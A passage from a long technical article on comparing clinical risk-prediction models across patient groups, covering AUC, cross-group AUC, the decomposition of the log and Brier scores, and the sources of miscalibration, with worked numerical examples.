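| 0.857 | 35% | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| 0.308 | 65% | 69.2% | 69.2% |

The average is 0.35 × 0.857 + 0.65 × 0.692 = 0.75, which is Group A's AUC.

The reason is that accuracy in the imagined clinic is (1 − t) × true-positive rate + t × true-negative rate. Because the balanced scores are calibrated, the weights 1 − t and t are also the chances that the patient we drew survives or dies, respectively. If they survive, the true-positive rate is the chance that a random patient who dies scores at least as high as they do. If they die, the true-negative rate is the chance that a random survivor scores lower. Both compare one patient who dies with one who survives, as AUC does. Ties count fully in the first comparison and not at all in the second, so on average they count half.

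The theorem as printed in the preprint has an extra factor of one half in front of the average, which must be a mistake. A perfect classifier is 100% accurate at every base rate, so the printed formula would give it an AUC of 0.5 instead of 1.

The identity shows a weakness in comparing AUCs, which is that the model's own scores determine the base rates that go into the average. These base rates are 14% and 69% for Group A and 43% and 59% for Group D, although both groups have an actual base rate of 20%. Flores and colleagues make this objection to comparing different models by AUC, and it applies equally to one model in two groups. Each group's AUC describes performance in a different set of imaginary clinics, all of which may differ from a hospital with a 20% death rate.

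The identity also requires calibrated scores. For a miscalibrated group such as B, the AUC equals the average accuracy the model would have if the hospital replaced each score with the death rate observed at that score.

### Ranking patients from different groups

So far each AUC has compared patients only with others in the same group, but hospitals usually compare patients across groups. If a ward has ten closely monitored beds and fills them in order of risk, patients from Groups A and B compete for the same beds.

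In 2019 Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou proposed the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, to measure ranking across groups. It is the probability that a random patient from one group who has the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient from another group who does not. Two groups have two xAUCs, because the patient with the outcome can come from either group.

In our example they are very different. A patient from Group A who dies outranks a survivor from Group B in 97,920 of 174,000 pairs (56%) and ranks below the survivor in the other 44%. A patient from Group B who dies outranks a survivor from Group A in 97% of pairs. The model's scores for Group B are far too high, which harms Group A on a shared list even though Group A's own scores are perfectly calibrated.

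The problem does not show in either group's AUC, and neither AUC would change if the hospital fixed it. The table compares the original scores with the recalibrated ones, which are 0.04 and 0.64 for Group B's patients.

| Patient who died | Patient who survived | Pairs | AUC, original scores | AUC, Group B recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 160,000 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Group B | Group B | 113,100 | 0.838 | 0.838 |
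| Group A | Group B | 174,000 | 0.563 | 0.938 |
| Group B | Group A | 104,000 | 0.974 | 0.738 |
| Either | Either | 551,100 | 0.751 | 0.825 |

Recalibration raises the AUC for all the hospital's patients together from 0.751 to 0.825, but the two cross-group AUCs still differ, now in the opposite direction. In Group B, 34 patients die despite a correct risk of 4%, and they all score below everyone in Group A. Cross-group AUCs can therefore differ even when the scores are correct.

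### Why an overall AUC is not an average of group AUCs

The last row of the table combines the four rows above it, and about half of all the pairs are cross-group pairs. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives the general rule that the overall AUC is an average of every within-group and cross-group AUC, each weighted by its share of all pairs. In general, no weighting of the within-group AUCs alone will reproduce the overall AUC.

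The overall AUC can be higher or lower than the weighted average of the group AUCs. With the original scores, the AUCs of Groups A and B average 0.787 when weighted by the number of pairs in each group, but the overall AUC is 0.751. In a six-person example from Sudjianto and Liu, the group AUCs are 1.0 and 0.5, and the overall AUC is 0.889, above their weighted average of 0.75. Someone who saw only the overall AUC would not know that the model ranks people in one group no better than chance.

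An overall AUC can lie outside the range of the group AUCs. Suppose a model's only input is whether a patient is young or old. It correctly gives each of 1,000 young patients a 10% risk of death and each of 1,000 old patients a 50% risk. Everyone in a group has the same score, so the AUC within each group is 0.5. The overall AUC is 0.738, because the model ranks old patients who die above young patients who survive.

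Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its values in the groups. Accuracy and the log score are collapsible, but AUC is not. With equal numbers in Groups A and B, the overall accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 87.6%, halfway between 84.0% and 91.2%, and the overall log score is 0.489, halfway between 0.395 and 0.582. A hospital can therefore trace a poor overall log score to particular groups, but for AUC it also needs the comparisons between patients in different groups.

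### One AUC for each group against everyone

The number of cross-group comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. Five groups give 25 AUCs, of which 20 are cross-group. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a simpler measure. Its group-level AUC uses every pair in which at least one of the two patients belongs to the group, so each group has only one figure.

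They tested it on PREVENT, a set of equations that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The test data covered 166,088 people in the United States. The outcome in this analysis was an event caused by narrowed arteries, which 1.8% of the people had.

| Group | Within-group AUC | Group-level AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 |
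| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 |

Within groups, PREVENT ranks Asian people slightly more accurately than it ranks Black or White people. But the group-level figure, which measures how well the model ranks a group's members against everyone else, is clearly lower for Asian people. Switching from the within-group to the group-level figure has the opposite effect for people with public insurance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual within-group AUC can miss real differences in how well a model ranks a group's members against everyone else.

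A second analysis by Wang and colleagues makes their results hard to interpret. It uses the concordance index, which is related to AUC but also accounts for when each event happened. The group-level version of this index is 0.840 for Asian people, 0.765 for Black people and 0.767 for White people, so Asian people go from worst to best. Hispanic people also move from below non-Hispanic people to above them (0.841 against 0.775), and the figure for people with public insurance falls to 0.630. Both analyses use the same patients and equations. Wang and colleagues call the two patterns "related but not identical", which seems too mild for a reversal. Until someone explains it, neither set of figures can safely be used to say in which groups PREVENT ranks people poorly.

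The group-level AUC also has limits in any dataset. For a small group, almost all the pairs it covers compare a member with an outsider. Black people made up 5.5% of the test data, so if events were equally common in every group, only about 3% of the pairs in their group-level AUC would compare two Black people. The measure also does not distinguish which of the two patients belongs to the group, so it cannot show whether a wrongly ordered pair disadvantages the group member or the outsider.

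In our two-group example, the cross-group AUCs are 0.563 and 0.974, but most of that gap disappears in the group-level AUCs, which are 0.729 for Group A and 0.752 for Group B. The group-level AUCs are close because every cross-group pair counts towards both.

The group-level and overall AUCs are less stable than the ordinary AUC within a group. If deaths become more common in one group, the weights on the different kinds of pair change, so both AUCs can change even under label shift. They also change if the hospital recalibrates only one group, as the table for Groups A and B showed. But an error that affects all patients alike, such as doubling everyone's predicted odds of death, leaves the order of the whole list unchanged and so doesn't change any AUC in this section.

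## The log score combines base rate, sharpness and calibration

Doubling every patient's predicted odds of death changes the log score but not the AUC. In Group A, it raises the predicted probabilities from 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.18 and 0.75, and the log score rises from 0.395 to 0.426. The log score also depends on how common the outcome is and how well the model separates the patients, so a difference in log score between two groups is harder to interpret.

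### What each patient adds

A risk score of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.105 if the patient dies and 2.303 if the patient survives. Raising the score to 0.99 lowers the penalty for a death to 0.010 but doubles the penalty for a survival to 4.605. For a patient whose real risk is 90%, the average penalty rises from 0.325 to 0.470.

Most of Group B's total loss comes from moderate penalties on many patients. The 816 survivors who scored 0.4 each add 0.511, and together they account for 72% of the loss. Confident mistakes on the 54 survivors who scored 0.9 contribute another 21%, although these patients make up only 5% of the group.

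The log score is an average over patients, so its sampling error is easy to calculate. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) gives a formula equivalent to dividing the standard deviation of the penalties by the square root of the number of patients. The standard errors are 0.019 for Group A and 0.014 for Group B, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap of 0.188 between the groups' log scores.

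### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a predicted probability and an outcome into a penalty. It is proper if no prediction has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher one. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) explains that researchers first thought of scoring rules as a way to reward human experts for their forecasts. Under a proper rule, an expert has no reason to report a probability they don't believe. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952.

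The proof that the log score is strictly proper is short. Suppose a patient's true risk is q and the model gives p. The expected penalty is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope as p changes is

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The denominator is always positive, so the slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q. The expected penalty therefore has its only minimum at p = q.

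The average absolute difference between score and outcome lacks this property, and Van Calster and colleagues class it as improper. For a patient with a 10% risk, using the true risk as the score gives an expected absolute difference of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while a score of 0 gives only 0.10. A developer who tuned a model on this measure would get the best result by assigning a 0% risk to every patient whose true risk was below 50%.

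They call AUC semi-proper, because the correct probabilities give the highest expected AUC, but so do any other scores in the same order.

### Deriving the three parts

The decomposition needs two definitions. The entropy of a risk q is

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Entropy is the expected penalty for a patient whose risk is q when the model predicts exactly q. It measures the uncertainty that remains even when the predicted probability is right. It is zero when q is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.693, when q is 0.5.

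The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true risk q and the model's score p is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the extra expected penalty for predicting p when the risk is q. By the proof above, it is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise.

Bröcker's derivation, adapted to patients who live or die, has four steps:

1. Sort the patients by risk score. Among those with score p, let q be the share who died. Their average penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which equals H(q) + D(q, p).
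2. Average over all patients. The log score is the average of H(q) plus the average of D(q, p).
3. Now imagine a model that gives everyone the group's base rate. Its log score is the entropy of the base rate. By the same argument as in step 2, it is also the average of H(q) plus the average of D(q, base rate).
4. The average of H(q) is therefore the entropy of the base rate minus the average of D(q, base rate). Put this into step 2.

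The result is

log score = entropy of the base rate − sharpness + miscalibration

Sharpness is the average divergence between the observed death rate at each score and the base rate. Miscalibration is the average divergence between those death rates and the scores. Neither can be negative. Sharpness depends on which patients share a score, but not on the value of that score. In information theory, sharpness is the mutual information between score and outcome, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes.

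Bröcker shows that every strictly proper score splits this way, for any finite number of possible outcomes. He also warns that when forecasts are miscalibrated, the theory does not determine which of two forecasts will score better, because poor calibration in one can outweigh poor sharpness in the other. Groups A and B show the same trade-off within a single model.

### The decomposition for Groups A and B

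| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the base rate | 0.500 | 0.386 |
| Sharpness (subtract) | 0.106 | 0.146 |
| Miscalibration (add) | 0 | 0.342 |
| Log score | 0.395 | 0.582 |

(Group A's figures seem to give 0.394 only because of rounding.)

Group B has the advantage in base rate and sharpness. Its base rate is further from 50%, so its outcomes are less uncertain to begin with, and the model sorts its patients by risk better, as the AUC also showed. Without miscalibration, its log score would be 0.241, far better than Group A's. Miscalibration adds 0.342, which outweighs both advantages.

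Most of the miscalibration comes from patients with the lower score. The model gave 850 patients a 40% risk, but only 4% died, a miscalibration of 0.359 per patient. It gave the other 150 a 90% risk, but 64% died, a miscalibration of 0.243 per patient. Weighted by group size, the lower-score group contributes 0.305 of the overall 0.342.

Group B's log score is also worse than 0.386, the entropy of the 13% base rate and the score for giving all 1,000 patients that probability. A doctor who needs a probability would be better off using 13% for every patient than using the model's output, even though the output contains useful information about who is at higher risk. A log score above the entropy of the base rate is always a sign of miscalibration, because sharpness can only lower the score. Sudjianto and Liu's rule of thumb is that a high AUC with a poor log loss means the probabilities need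 recalibration. The entropy makes this rule more precise by giving a reference point for what counts as poor.

Miscalibration is also the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove, and *V-ECE* (2026) uses this definition to estimate it. Recalibrating Group B would improve its log score without changing its AUC or its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, and Group B would then do better than Group A on all three metrics.

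This is harder to measure with real data, because a model may give almost every patient a different score, leaving no group with the same score in which to count deaths. The usual solution is to bin patients by score, but the result depends on the choice of bins. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends an algorithm that chooses the bins. It sorts patients by score and merges neighbours wherever the death rate would otherwise fall as the score rises. The three parts then add up exactly, and neither sharpness nor miscalibration can be negative. However, the algorithm fits the death rates to the same patients used to evaluate the model, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually seem slightly miscalibrated in a finite sample.

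### Comparing log scores across groups

Log scores depend on how common deaths are in each group, so hospitals should not simply compare them instead of accuracy or AUC. Groups A and C have the same AUC and perfectly calibrated scores, but their log scores are 0.395 and 0.164, mostly because deaths are rarer in Group C.

Groups with equal base rates can still have different log scores, even when predictions are perfectly calibrated. Group D has the same base rate as Group A and is also perfectly calibrated, but its log score is 0.493 because its patients' risks are close together. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, makes this point about the Brier score with three imaginary populations, each with a base rate of 50%. Everyone's risk is 50% in the first, risks are uniform between 0 and 1 in the second, and half the people have a risk of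 0 and half a risk of 1 in the third. Predicting each person's true risk would give log scores of 0.693, 0.500 and 0. Hoessly recommends comparing scores only within the same population.

A low log score doesn't guarantee calibration either. Suppose a model gave everyone in Group C a 10% risk, twice the actual death rate. Its log score would be 0.215, much better than the perfectly calibrated model's score in Group A.

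A common remedy is to divide by the entropy of the base rate:

normalised log score = 1 − log score / entropy of the base rate

McFadden R-squared is the share of the group's initial uncertainty that the model removes. It is 0 for a model that gives everyone the base rate and 1 for a model that correctly predicts every outcome with certainty. Van Calster and colleagues list it under this name.

| | A | C | D | B | B, recalibrated |
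|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Entropy of the base rate | 0.500 | 0.199 | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| Log score | 0.395 | 0.164 | 0.493 | 0.582 | 0.241 |
| Entropy removed | 0.106 | 0.034 | 0.008 | −0.196 | 0.146 |
| Share removed | 21% | 17% | 2% | −51% | 38% |

Normalising reverses the order of Groups A and C. The raw log score is better in Group C, but the model removes 21% of the entropy in Group A and only 17% in Group C.

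The normalised score is useful if the hospital wants to know how informative the model is about a group. Its zero point is the same for every group, and it shows that the model's output for Group B is worse than using no model. But the score still depends on the base rate, as the same test gets 21% in one group and 17% in the other. It also doesn't show whether a low score comes from a poor model or from a homogeneous group of patients, such as Group D.

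The ranking also depends on the reference probability. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) normalises the log score by the entropy of this probability, and uses 50% for every dataset to avoid problems in comparing them. With that reference, the normalised score would be 43% in Group A and 76% in Group C, putting Group C ahead again.

People disagree in a similar way about dividing net benefit by the base rate. According to Van Calster and colleagues, data scientists and clinicians may like having a maximum of 1 in every population, while decision scientists object that the base rate is an important part of a model's clinical usefulness. The same objection applies to dividing by the entropy, which hides most of the difference between Groups A and C. Predictions remove three times as much entropy per patient in Group A as in Group C (0.106 against 0.034).

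The miscalibration term is probably the most useful of the three parts for comparing how well a model serves two groups, because its ideal value is zero in every group. It is zero in Groups A, C and D despite their different base rates and case mixes. But two groups with equal miscalibration terms can have prediction errors of different sizes. Doubling the predicted odds worsens the expected log score by 0.059 for a patient with a 50% risk, but by only 0.003 for a patient with a 1% risk.

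### How the Brier score differs

The Brier score, which averages squared errors, is also strictly proper, and its decomposition has the same form. The product of the base rate and one minus the base rate replaces the entropy, sharpness is the variance of the observed death rates across patients, and miscalibration is the average squared gap between those rates and the scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
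|---|---|---|
| Base rate × (1 − base rate) | 0.160 | 0.113 |
| Sharpness (subtract) | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Miscalibration (add) | 0 | 0.120 |
| Brier score | 0.120 | 0.188 |

The two scores agree here. Group B is again better on base rate and sharpness but worse overall, and it scores worse than predicting the base rate for everyone would. Normalising also reverses the order of Groups A and C, with 25% for A and 11% for C.

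The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat probabilities near 0 and 1. Hoessly gives an example where an event has a 10% chance, one model predicts 0% and another predicts 25%. The 0% model has the better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.1125, but its expected log score is infinite, compared with 0.398 for the 25% model. A doctor deciding whether to monitor a patient would probably prefer the 25% model, which has the better log score.

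The log score also penalizes equally large errors differently depending on their direction. If a patient's risk is 10%, predicting 5% adds 0.021 to the expected log penalty, while predicting 15% adds 0.011. Either prediction adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier penalty. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, in general, when two forecasts have equally large errors, the one closer to 50% gets the better log score.

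These differences can change a ranking. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts, including one from the Korean Space Weather Agency and one from Trinity College Dublin. The Korean forecast was mostly well calibrated and had the better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193), but its log score was infinite, while the Dublin forecast's was 0.587. A single event that a forecast gave zero probability is enough to make its average log score infinite.

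Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin". His objection has some force for clinical models, because a software fault that outputs a single zero for a patient who dies would make the log score useless for comparing groups. But a predicted death risk of zero may also lead staff to stop watching a patient, so a severe penalty seems right, if not an infinite one.

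Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, defends the log score because it is the only strictly proper score that is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. Locality matters for forecasts with many possible outcomes, but it is no reason to prefer the log score to the Brier score when a patient either lives or dies, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. Du's other argument, that the log score can be interpreted directly as an amount of information, also applies to two outcomes. Dividing the score by 0.693 converts it to bits.

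### The log score as an average over thresholds

Unlike accuracy, the log score doesn't depend on a threshold, but the two are related. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted average of the losses from wrong decisions over all thresholds. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier version of the result to 1966.

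A threshold of t implies that the harms of a false alarm and a missed case are in the ratio t to 1 − t, so we can count t for each false alarm and 1 − t for each miss. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes the general formula as

score = ∫ w(t) × (cost of the decision at threshold t) dt

where t runs from 0 to 1 and w(t) is the weight on each threshold. Different weights give different proper scores. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists a constant weight of 2 for the Brier score and a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) for the log score.

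We can check this for a patient with a score of 0.6 who dies. The model misses this death at every threshold t above 0.6, and each miss has a loss of 1 − t. Multiplying by the weight gives (1 − t)/(t(1 − t)) = 1/t, and the integral of 1/t from 0.6 to 1 is −ln 0.6 = 0.511, which is the log penalty for this patient. For a patient with the same score who survives, the weighted losses from false alarms at thresholds up to 0.6 integrate to −ln 0.4.

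Accuracy can be described the same way, with all the weight on a threshold of 0.5. So can AUC when the scores are calibrated, but its weights differ from group to group. The log score uses the same weights for every model and group.

The log score also weights thresholds very unevenly. It gives equal weight to equal intervals of log odds, so thresholds between 0.1% and 1% together have about the same weight as those between 1% and 10%. In the Brier score, the lower range has a tenth of the weight of the higher one. The total weight in the log score is infinite, but the score itself usually is not, because the loss from decisions shrinks towards zero at extreme thresholds.

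### Thresholds that no doctor would use

Under this representation, a proper score averages over many decisions that no doctor would face, because only a narrow range of thresholds makes sense in most clinical decisions. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) develops the case against the Brier score with a series of examples.

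One example compares two tests for cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes, at a base rate of 20%. A missed case leads to a recurrence, and the operation that would prevent it is fairly benign, so it is reasonable to operate when the risk is above about 5%. The first test has a true-positive rate of 95% and a true-negative rate of 50%, and the second has a true-positive rate of 50% and a true-negative rate of 95%. When each test result is converted into the correct risk, the second test has the better Brier score (0.117 against 0.139, where lower is better), even though it misses half of the cases. The first test has a much higher net benefit at the 5% threshold (0.169 against 0.098).

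They also compared two miscalibrated models with the same AUC, one that overestimated every patient's log odds by 1 and one that underestimated them by 1. Overestimation is the safer mistake when missed cases are the greater danger, and the model that overestimated had the higher net benefit at a 5% decision threshold (0.158 against 0.148). However, the model that underestimated had the better Brier score (0.154 against 0.171).

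Switching to the log score doesn't help in either example. The test that misses half the cases scores 0.393, and the one that finds nearly all of them scores 0.418, where lower is better. Among the miscalibrated models, the one that underestimates scores about 0.02 better. The log score gives heavy weight to thresholds near zero, but the thresholds that matter here are around 5%.

Assel and colleagues argue only that a hospital should not use the Brier score to decide whether to adopt a model or which of two models to pick. They accept that the score measures the overall quality of predictions, and have used it themselves in the early stages of developing models.

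In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores and colleagues reply that the problem is the range of thresholds the score averages over, not the averaging itself. If clinicians can agree that the threshold lies between, say, 5% and 20%, the score can average over only that range. They recalculated the examples from Assel and colleagues with a restricted Brier score and found rankings close to those by net benefit at 5%. They also derive a restricted log score, which clips the model's scores to the chosen range.

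Flores and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, a drug used to prevent breast cancer. Guidelines set different risk thresholds for taking it, from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers compared four models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst log score over all thresholds (0.193, against 0.155 or 0.156 for the others), but the best when the score was restricted to thresholds between 1.66% and 3% (0.0123 against 0.0153). A clinic that chose a model by the ordinary log score would therefore have rejected the one best suited to this decision.

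The restricted score ignores errors that stay entirely outside the chosen range, so a model can score well while giving badly wrong probabilities there. This is harmless if doctors use the model only for the decision in question, but not if they also quote its probabilities to patients. The restricted score also requires someone to choose the range, as does net benefit.

For Groups A and B, we can calculate how much each range of thresholds contributes to the log score, and compare that with the contribution from the best rule that ignores the records. That rule flags everyone when the threshold is below the base rate and nobody when it is above.

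| Thresholds | A: model | A: ignoring records | B: model | B: ignoring records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.143 | 0.233 | 0.353 | 0.176 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.146 | 0.162 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| Above 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| All thresholds | 0.395 | 0.500 | 0.582 | 0.386 |

The totals for the rule that ignores the records are the entropies of the two base rates, as they should be. (Some columns differ from their totals by 0.001 because of rounding.)

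In this example, Group B's log score is worse than Group A's because of thresholds between 10% and 40%, where the model flags every patient in Group B and its decisions produce twice the loss of decisions made without it. Those are plausible thresholds for closer monitoring of a patient who might die. Between 40% and about 75%, a range that includes the 50% threshold used for accuracy, the model's decisions produce less loss in Group B than in Group A. Thresholds below 10% and above 90% add 0.105 to each group's log score, so they don't contribute to the gap, though a real model with many scores close to 0 or 1 could behave differently.

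## How one model becomes miscalibrated for one group

Group B has a worse log score than Group A only because its risk scores are wrong. The model predicts 475 deaths among Group B's 1,000 patients, but 130 die. A model can be miscalibrated for one group and not another because of the group's base rate, how its measurements relate to risk, or the records developers used to fit the model.

### Four levels of calibration

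Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before:

- Mean calibration requires only that the average score equals the base rate.
- Weak calibration also requires that the scores are, on average, neither too extreme nor too close together.
- Moderate calibration requires the right frequency at every score, which is what "calibrated" has meant so far.
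- Strong calibration requires the right frequency for every combination of predictor values. Van Calster and colleagues regard this as utopian.

Even a strongly calibrated model can give incorrect scores for some demographic groups. If race is not one of the model's predictors, patients of different races can have the same predictor values, and therefore the same score, but different risks.

Analysts check weak calibration by fitting a line to the log odds:

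log odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × log odds of the score

The slope should be 1. A lower slope means the scores are too extreme, and a higher one means they are too moderate. To measure overall over- or underprediction, analysts fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept, which should be 0.

Group B has an intercept of −2.24 and a slope of 1.44. The intercept means that the predicted odds are about nine times too high overall. The slope is above 1 because the error is larger at lower scores. The predicted odds are 16 times too high for patients who score 0.4 and five times too high for those who score 0.9.

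Checking moderate calibration requires a full calibration curve, which plots the observed frequency against the score. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it, and consider it defensible to check only the intercept and slope in small datasets. Group B has only 130 deaths, and many real minority groups have far fewer.

### Summary measures and their weaknesses

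Studies of intensive care often report the standardised mortality ratio (SMR), which is observed deaths divided by predicted deaths. Group B's is 130 / 475 = 0.27. The SMR measures only mean calibration, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the model gave Group A scores of 0.05 and 0.80 instead of 0.10 and 0.60, it would predict 40 + 160 = 200 deaths, the number that occurred, and the SMR would be 1. But the low scores would be half the true risk and the high scores a third above it.

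*Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* defines the ICI as the average absolute difference between each patient's predicted risk and the observed risk that a smoothed calibration curve gives for that prediction. Because the differences are absolute, overestimates and underestimates don't cancel. E50 and E90 are the median and 90th percentile of the same differences. The example here has only two scores, so it needs no smoothing. The ICI is 0.08 for the distorted version of Group A and 0.345 for Group B.

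Machine-learning papers more often use the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort patients into bins by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. For the distorted Group A, the ECE is 0 with one bin and 0.08 with two. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) describes how few bins can hide local errors, while many bins make the estimate noisier, especially for rare outcomes.

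Chance alone also raises the ECE, which is a more serious problem for comparing groups. Suppose a bin contains patients whose risk is exactly 20%, and the model gives them all 20%. The observed frequency will miss 20% by about 1.0 percentage point on average if the bin has 1,000 patients, and by about 4.5 points if it has 50. Because the ECE takes absolute values, these misses add up instead of cancelling, and a perfectly calibrated model looks worse in the smaller group. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, calculated the ECE on random subsets of the same 771 test items and got an average of 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500.

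A difference in group size can make calibration measures show a racial gap where none exists. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise malignant skin lesions on a Brazilian dataset with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. Ranking performance didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but several calibration measures, calculated in the usual way, were better for light-skinned patients. These differences disappeared when the researchers randomly sampled light-skinned patients to match the size of the smaller group.

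Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect, so the disappearance alone proves little. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore simulated a million cases with known risks. With perfectly calibrated scores, the ECE was significantly higher in a tenth of the test data than in all of it. The effect faded as they made the scores less calibrated, because the real miscalibration was much larger than the noise. Sample size had little effect on the miscalibration term of the log or Brier score. These results matter most for recalibrated models, whose remaining errors are small enough for noise to dominate.

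### A different base rate

The simplest cause of miscalibration in one group is a difference in base rate that the model's predictors don't explain. Suppose a hospital fits a model to all its patients. Overall, 12% of them die, but in one group only 8% die, and the difference is a label shift.

Bayes' rule says that the odds of death, given a patient's findings, are the odds of the base rate times a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common those findings are among patients who die than among those who survive. Under label shift it is the same in the group as in the pool, and only the base rate changes. This gives the odds adjustment used earlier for Groups A and C:

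correct odds = model's odds × (odds of the group's base rate / odds of the pooled base rate)

The factor is (0.08 / 0.92) / (0.12 / 0.88) = 0.638 for every patient in the group. A score of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.429. Multiplying by 0.638 gives odds of 0.273, or a risk of 21.5%.

| Model's score | Correct risk in the group | Overprediction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 3.4 |
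| 30% | 21.5% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 38.9% | 11.1 |
| 90% | 85.2% | 4.8 |

The correction keeps the patients in order and leaves the group's AUC unchanged, so an audit that compared AUCs would miss the problem.

The error is small for the majority. If the group makes up a fifth of the hospital's patients, the base rate among the rest is 13%, and a score of 30% for one of them should be 32.0%. The smaller the group, the closer the pooled base rate is to everyone else's, and the more of the error falls on the group.

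With the test from Groups A and C, the pooled model gives scores of 0.45 and 0.057, while the group's true risks are 0.34 and 0.037. The AUC is still 0.750. The SMR is 0.71, but the log score is only slightly worse, at 0.234 instead of the 0.227 that correct scores would give. A moderate difference in base rates can therefore produce a striking SMR with little harm to the log score. It would take a much larger error to produce a gap in log score as large as Group B's.

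The correction works only if the label shift assumption holds. If fewer patients in a group die because they are younger, and the model already uses age correctly, its scores are right and the correction would make them wrong. *Calibration* describes a model of coronary artery disease that was developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease and tested on patients in Innsbruck, of whom 44% had it. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04, and its scores were too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. Because the disease was more common there, the correction would have raised every score and made the overestimation worse.

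### The same measurement with a different meaning

A measurement can also mean different things in two groups. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, and a high level in a newly admitted patient suggests that the kidneys are failing. The same level may be normal for someone with long-standing kidney disease. A severity score that does not account for a patient's usual level rates both patients as equally ill. If a high reading doubles the predicted odds, a patient whose real risk is 10% gets a predicted risk of 18%.

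If many patients in one group have chronically raised creatinine, the model will overpredict deaths in that group. Unlike a difference in base rate, this error affects only some of the group's patients, so it can also rank patients within the group incorrectly and lower the group's AUC. Van Calster and colleagues mention a related cause, which is that measurement error can differ between settings, for example because laboratories use different test kits.

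The recorded outcome can also mean different things in different groups. If doctors tend to miss depression in one group, a model trained to predict recorded diagnoses will learn to assign that group a low risk, and its predictions will match the records.

A model can also appear to overpredict because doctors act on its predictions and prevent some of the deaths, as Neher and Wolfson (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of death without treatment. If doctors respond by giving them a drug that halves the risk, about 15 will die instead of 30, and the SMR will be 0.5. A group that receives the drug more often will have a lower SMR for that reason alone. Neher and Wolfson propose judging calibration against an estimate of each patient's outcome without treatment.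 This estimate depends on having recorded why doctors treated some patients and not others.

### Missing predictors, small groups and drift

A model can't account for a cause of risk that it has no data on. If poor access to follow-up care makes a cancer more likely to return, and access differs between groups, a model without data on access will average over that difference. Its scores may be correct on average across all patients but wrong within each group.

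Underrepresentation in the training data can make a group's scores wrong when the predictors relate to the outcome differently in that group. The fitting procedure minimises the average error, and a small group contributes little to that average. Developers also have too few records from the group to learn the difference separately. If the relationship is the same in every group, the majority's records are informative about everyone, so a small share of the data doesn't by itself make a group's scores wrong. A very flexible model may instead overfit the random noise in its training data, which makes its scores too extreme on new patients.

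Calibration also drifts over time as treatments, referral patterns and patients change. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, notes that the established STS scores stay in use partly because their developers re-estimate them periodically. Drift explains a difference in calibration between groups only if it has affected them unequally.

### Intensive-care scores in four ethnic groups

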